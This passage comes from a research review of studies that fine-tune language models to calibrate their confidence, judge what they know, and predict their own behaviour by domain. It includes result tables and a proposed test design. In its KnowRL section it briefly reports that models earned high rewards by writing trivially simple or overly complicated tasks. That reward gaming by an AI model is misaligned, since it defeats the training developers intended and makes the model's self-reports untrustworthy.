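Steyvers and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini on three datasets they had kept out of training. They had also trained some versions of the model on a second task, picking which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

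| Questions | AUROC before | Trained on ratings | Trained on both tasks | ECE before | Trained on ratings | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legal | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Training on both tasks raised AUROC significantly on all three sets. It also brought calibration error to 0.15 in both medicine and law, removing the earlier difference between them. But AUROC rose by 0.08 in each of these two fields, so it was still lower in law by the same amount. The model's confidence would be more useful to users in both fields than before, but they would still have more reason to check its legal answers than its medical ones.

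Calibration on common misconceptions was, if anything, worse after training. Before training, the model was badly overconfident on the training questions but only slightly miscalibrated on questions about misconceptions, so a general drop in confidence may have overcorrected on the latter.

The medical and legal questions also covered fields in which the model had already practised rating its confidence, since MMLU-Pro's 14 fields include health and law. The test shows that the gains carry over to new question sets and formats, such as clinical cases, but not that training in some fields improves confidence ratings in a field the model has never practised.

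Gains did not carry over reliably between confidence ratings and comparisons. After training only on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.69 on medical questions and 0.58 on legal ones, no better than before. Training only on ratings improved its comparisons on medical questions but not generally. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks separately. Comparing whole domains, as in "I am stronger in law than in chemistry", is a third task, so better ratings of single answers may not make such claims more accurate.

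### Asking the model whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question in one conversation and whether they knew the answer in another. The reward depends on both replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of a right answer is p, the average reward is 2p for saying "yes" and 1 for saying "no", so the model gets more reward by saying "yes" whenever p is above 50%. Someone who needs 90% reliability can't rely on that "yes", but they can still rank the model's answers by the probability it assigns to "yes".

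The training method is an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the model's parameters to make many variants, scores each one, and moves the original towards the variants that scored best. Park and colleagues measured sensitivity with a type 2 version of d', which compares how often the model says "yes" for questions it gets right and for those it gets wrong. In the table, bias is the share of "yes" replies minus accuracy.

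| Model | Type 2 d' before | After | Accuracy before | After | Bias before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% | +11 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% | −17 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% | −14 | +7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% | −27 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% | −39 | +2 |

Four of the five models also became more accurate, which makes their gains in sensitivity harder to interpret. The smallest Qwen model's gain is the easiest to interpret because its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Before training, it was right on 46% of the questions it claimed to know and 39% of the ones it said it did not know. After training, the figures were 64% and 28%.

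A model could learn to say "no" to obscure topics without checking what it knows. To test for this, Park and colleagues first taught models invented facts, then gave them the metacognitive training on real trivia only. The models became better at recognising which invented facts they had learned, so they weren't relying only on how famous a subject was. Park and colleagues also report gains on other datasets and in other languages. A model that improves overall can still be worse at spotting its errors in some fields than in others.

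### When the reward is consistency

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) trained two small models without grading any answers. Each model wrote tasks that it considered feasible or infeasible for itself, then judged the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward was the share of the eight judgements that agreed with the majority.

This reward, like the test in *Line of Duty*, measures consistency rather than competence, so a model can earn the full reward of 1 while being wrong about chemistry every time. An unsure model that gives each verdict half the time earns 0.64 on average. Training can therefore reinforce a false belief about chemistry. Kale and Dhami also found that models earned high rewards by writing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, and added filters to remove such tasks.

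The main test also measured consistency. After 30 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. The paper's headline gain of 28% for Llama is relative to its starting score, which equals an absolute gain of 9.4 percentage points. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen.

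The outside test is more persuasive because the models didn't write the questions. But it tests whether a question has an answer, and the answer to that is much the same for every model. Each model was compared only with itself before training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the consistency reward and how much from extra practice at judging tasks.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

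A developer could train a model to predict its own record rather than to state its confidence in single answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tried this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* with nine kinds of question. One kind asks how likely the model is to answer a given question correctly. Others ask, for example, whether changing the prompt would change its answer.

The skill score measures how much a model improves on a simple rule that uses only the overall frequencies. If a model's answers change in 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so a model that does the same gets a skill score of zero. The score also suits claims about domains, because it gives no credit to a model that states its average accuracy for every question.

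Zeng and colleagues built training examples from about 100 datasets and tested on four others, covering maths, coding, safety and social bias. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of question types raised the overall scores of all three models they trained, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Training on one type of question sometimes helped with others, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not generalise robustly.

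The overall score combines very different skills, so it is weak evidence of whether a model became better at predicting its accuracy in maths than in coding. The gains also need not involve self-knowledge. On questions about how often a change would alter an answer, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did. In another pair, the models did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Given these mixed results, Zeng and colleagues don't treat the gains as evidence of introspection.

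Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on records of how often each one answered "yes" to various families of questions. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour in new categories rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B. But Llama's tendency to answer "yes" also shifted by 0.27, compared with 0.05 for Gemma.

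A researcher therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe its behaviour before training. The column labels in their table suggest instead that its predictions fit the new behaviour (0.93) better than the old (0.74). The size of the shift is clear either way. If a researcher trains a model to report that it is right 60% of the time in chemistry, and the training also lowers its accuracy there to 50%, the report will be out of date as soon as the training ends.

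Zeng and colleagues had less trouble with this. They mostly used labels from before training, and found no significant difference when they updated the labels during training. Their method changed the models relatively little, and they tested each trained model against its own new behaviour.

The training did not consistently improve claims about accuracy by subject. After training on the "yes" records, the correlation between Gemma's claims and its accuracy across MMLU subjects fell from 0.23 to 0.20, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from −0.13 to −0.28. With only 34 subjects, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The records didn't include accuracy, so this was a hard test of transfer. It does not show what would happen if a developer trained a model on its own results in law and chemistry.

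In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples to predict details of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise, but have not tested, that a model has information about its next response available while processing the prompt, but that no single prompt activates information about how it behaves across many situations. If that is right, training a model to judge single chemistry answers would not by itself teach it how good it is at chemistry.

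### Training only the weakest domain

If a model monitors itself well in law and badly in chemistry, it seems sensible to aim the training at chemistry. A preregistered study tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and led to the earlier comparison of the model at two levels of precision. The model first took a diagnostic test in four domains. Fine-tuning then strengthened its confidence signal in the domain diagnosed as weak. For comparison, one version received the same amount of training without regard to domain, and another received training aimed at the wrong domain.

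Training for honesty did not improve self-knowledge by domain in the study, and none of the four planned hypotheses held up. In science, training doubled a gap in average log-probability from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d' did not improve. The study's explanation is that the diagnosis did not hold across the two levels of precision, so the training targeted a weakness that only one version of the model had.

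The failure is weak evidence against targeted training. The questions were open-ended, and the diagnosis used to choose the training target relied on the M-ratio, a flawed measure that Cacioli no longer uses for such questions. The result was evaluated with a related measure.

The wider gap in science doesn't show that the training worked, either. If every log-probability doubled, the gap between right and wrong answers would double too, but the answers would be ranked in the same order. Comparing AUROC before and after training would show whether the model had become better at spotting its errors or had only spread its log-probabilities further apart.

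Even with a sound measure, regression to the mean can make training on the weakest domain look successful. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.70 in all six domains, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, about what the typical interval in Cacioli's atlas implies. The lowest of the six scores will average about 0.64. Retesting that domain on new questions will give about 0.70, an apparent gain of 0.06 without any training. Comparison versions that receive other training help reveal this, because their scores will rise by the same amount. Confirming the weakness on new questions before training begins is better still.

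### A test that would answer the question

To find out whether honesty training improves self-knowledge by domain, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the questions by field, and keep some whole fields out of training. If chemistry is one of them, remove the chemistry questions from every training set, including general exams.
2. Test the model before training. For every question, record its answer and its confidence. Separately, ask it to estimate its accuracy in each field.
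3. Train one copy for honesty, and give another the same amount of training without the honesty reward.
4. Ask both copies the same questions, with the same prompts, and mark the answers again.
5. Report accuracy, bias and AUROC for each field. If accuracy has changed, also compare AUROC on the questions where the model was right both times or wrong both times.
6. Compare the trained copy with the original model after a simple recalibration. If the recalibrated original does as well, training has only taught the model a new scale.
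7. Compare the model's claims about each field with its accuracy after training, and check whether another model's claims fit that accuracy equally well.

Comparing two released models can't replace this test. Cacioli found signs of better monitoring in Claude Opus 4.5 than in Opus 4.1, for example, but a new release differs from the old one in much more than honesty training.

The main training studies meet some of the conditions:

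| Study | Same test before and after | Kept out of training | Accuracy | Comparison with another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Yes | Six other question sets, averaged | Close to that of ordinary training | A separate classifier judged the answers |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Yes | Medical, legal and misconception sets, but not health and law as fields | Hardly changed | None |
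| Park and colleagues | Yes | Other datasets and languages | Rose in four of five models | Other models tested, but not as predictors of the trained one |
| Kale and Dhami | Partly, since models wrote many of the tasks | An outside set, with no comparison of fields | Measured consistency instead | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Four datasets in different fields | Behaviour measured again after training | Yes |
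| Blandfort and Pawar | Yes | New categories and other behaviours | Behaviour measured again after training | Yes |

None of the six studies meets all the conditions. Those that train models' confidence in their answers do not check whether another model could make the same claims, and the two that do check this did not train models on their accuracy by field. Damani and colleagues come closest to meeting the condition on baselines, because they compare two kinds of training that lead to similar accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues come closest to meeting the condition on comparing fields.

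The test would need many questions. With 300 right and 100 wrong answers in a field, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.055. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on ratings alone raised AUROC on medical questions by only 0.04. Asking the same questions before and after training narrows the margin for the change, because both scores depend on the same sample of questions. But showing that chemistry improved more than law requires comparing two such changes, and the margin for that difference is wider than for either change alone.

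The easiest way to run this test may be to extend Steyvers and colleagues' design. A researcher could remove the health and law questions from MMLU-Pro before training, then test the model on the medical and legal sets. Asking the model to estimate its accuracy in both fields before and after training would also show whether more accurate confidence in single answers leads to more accurate claims about a whole domain.
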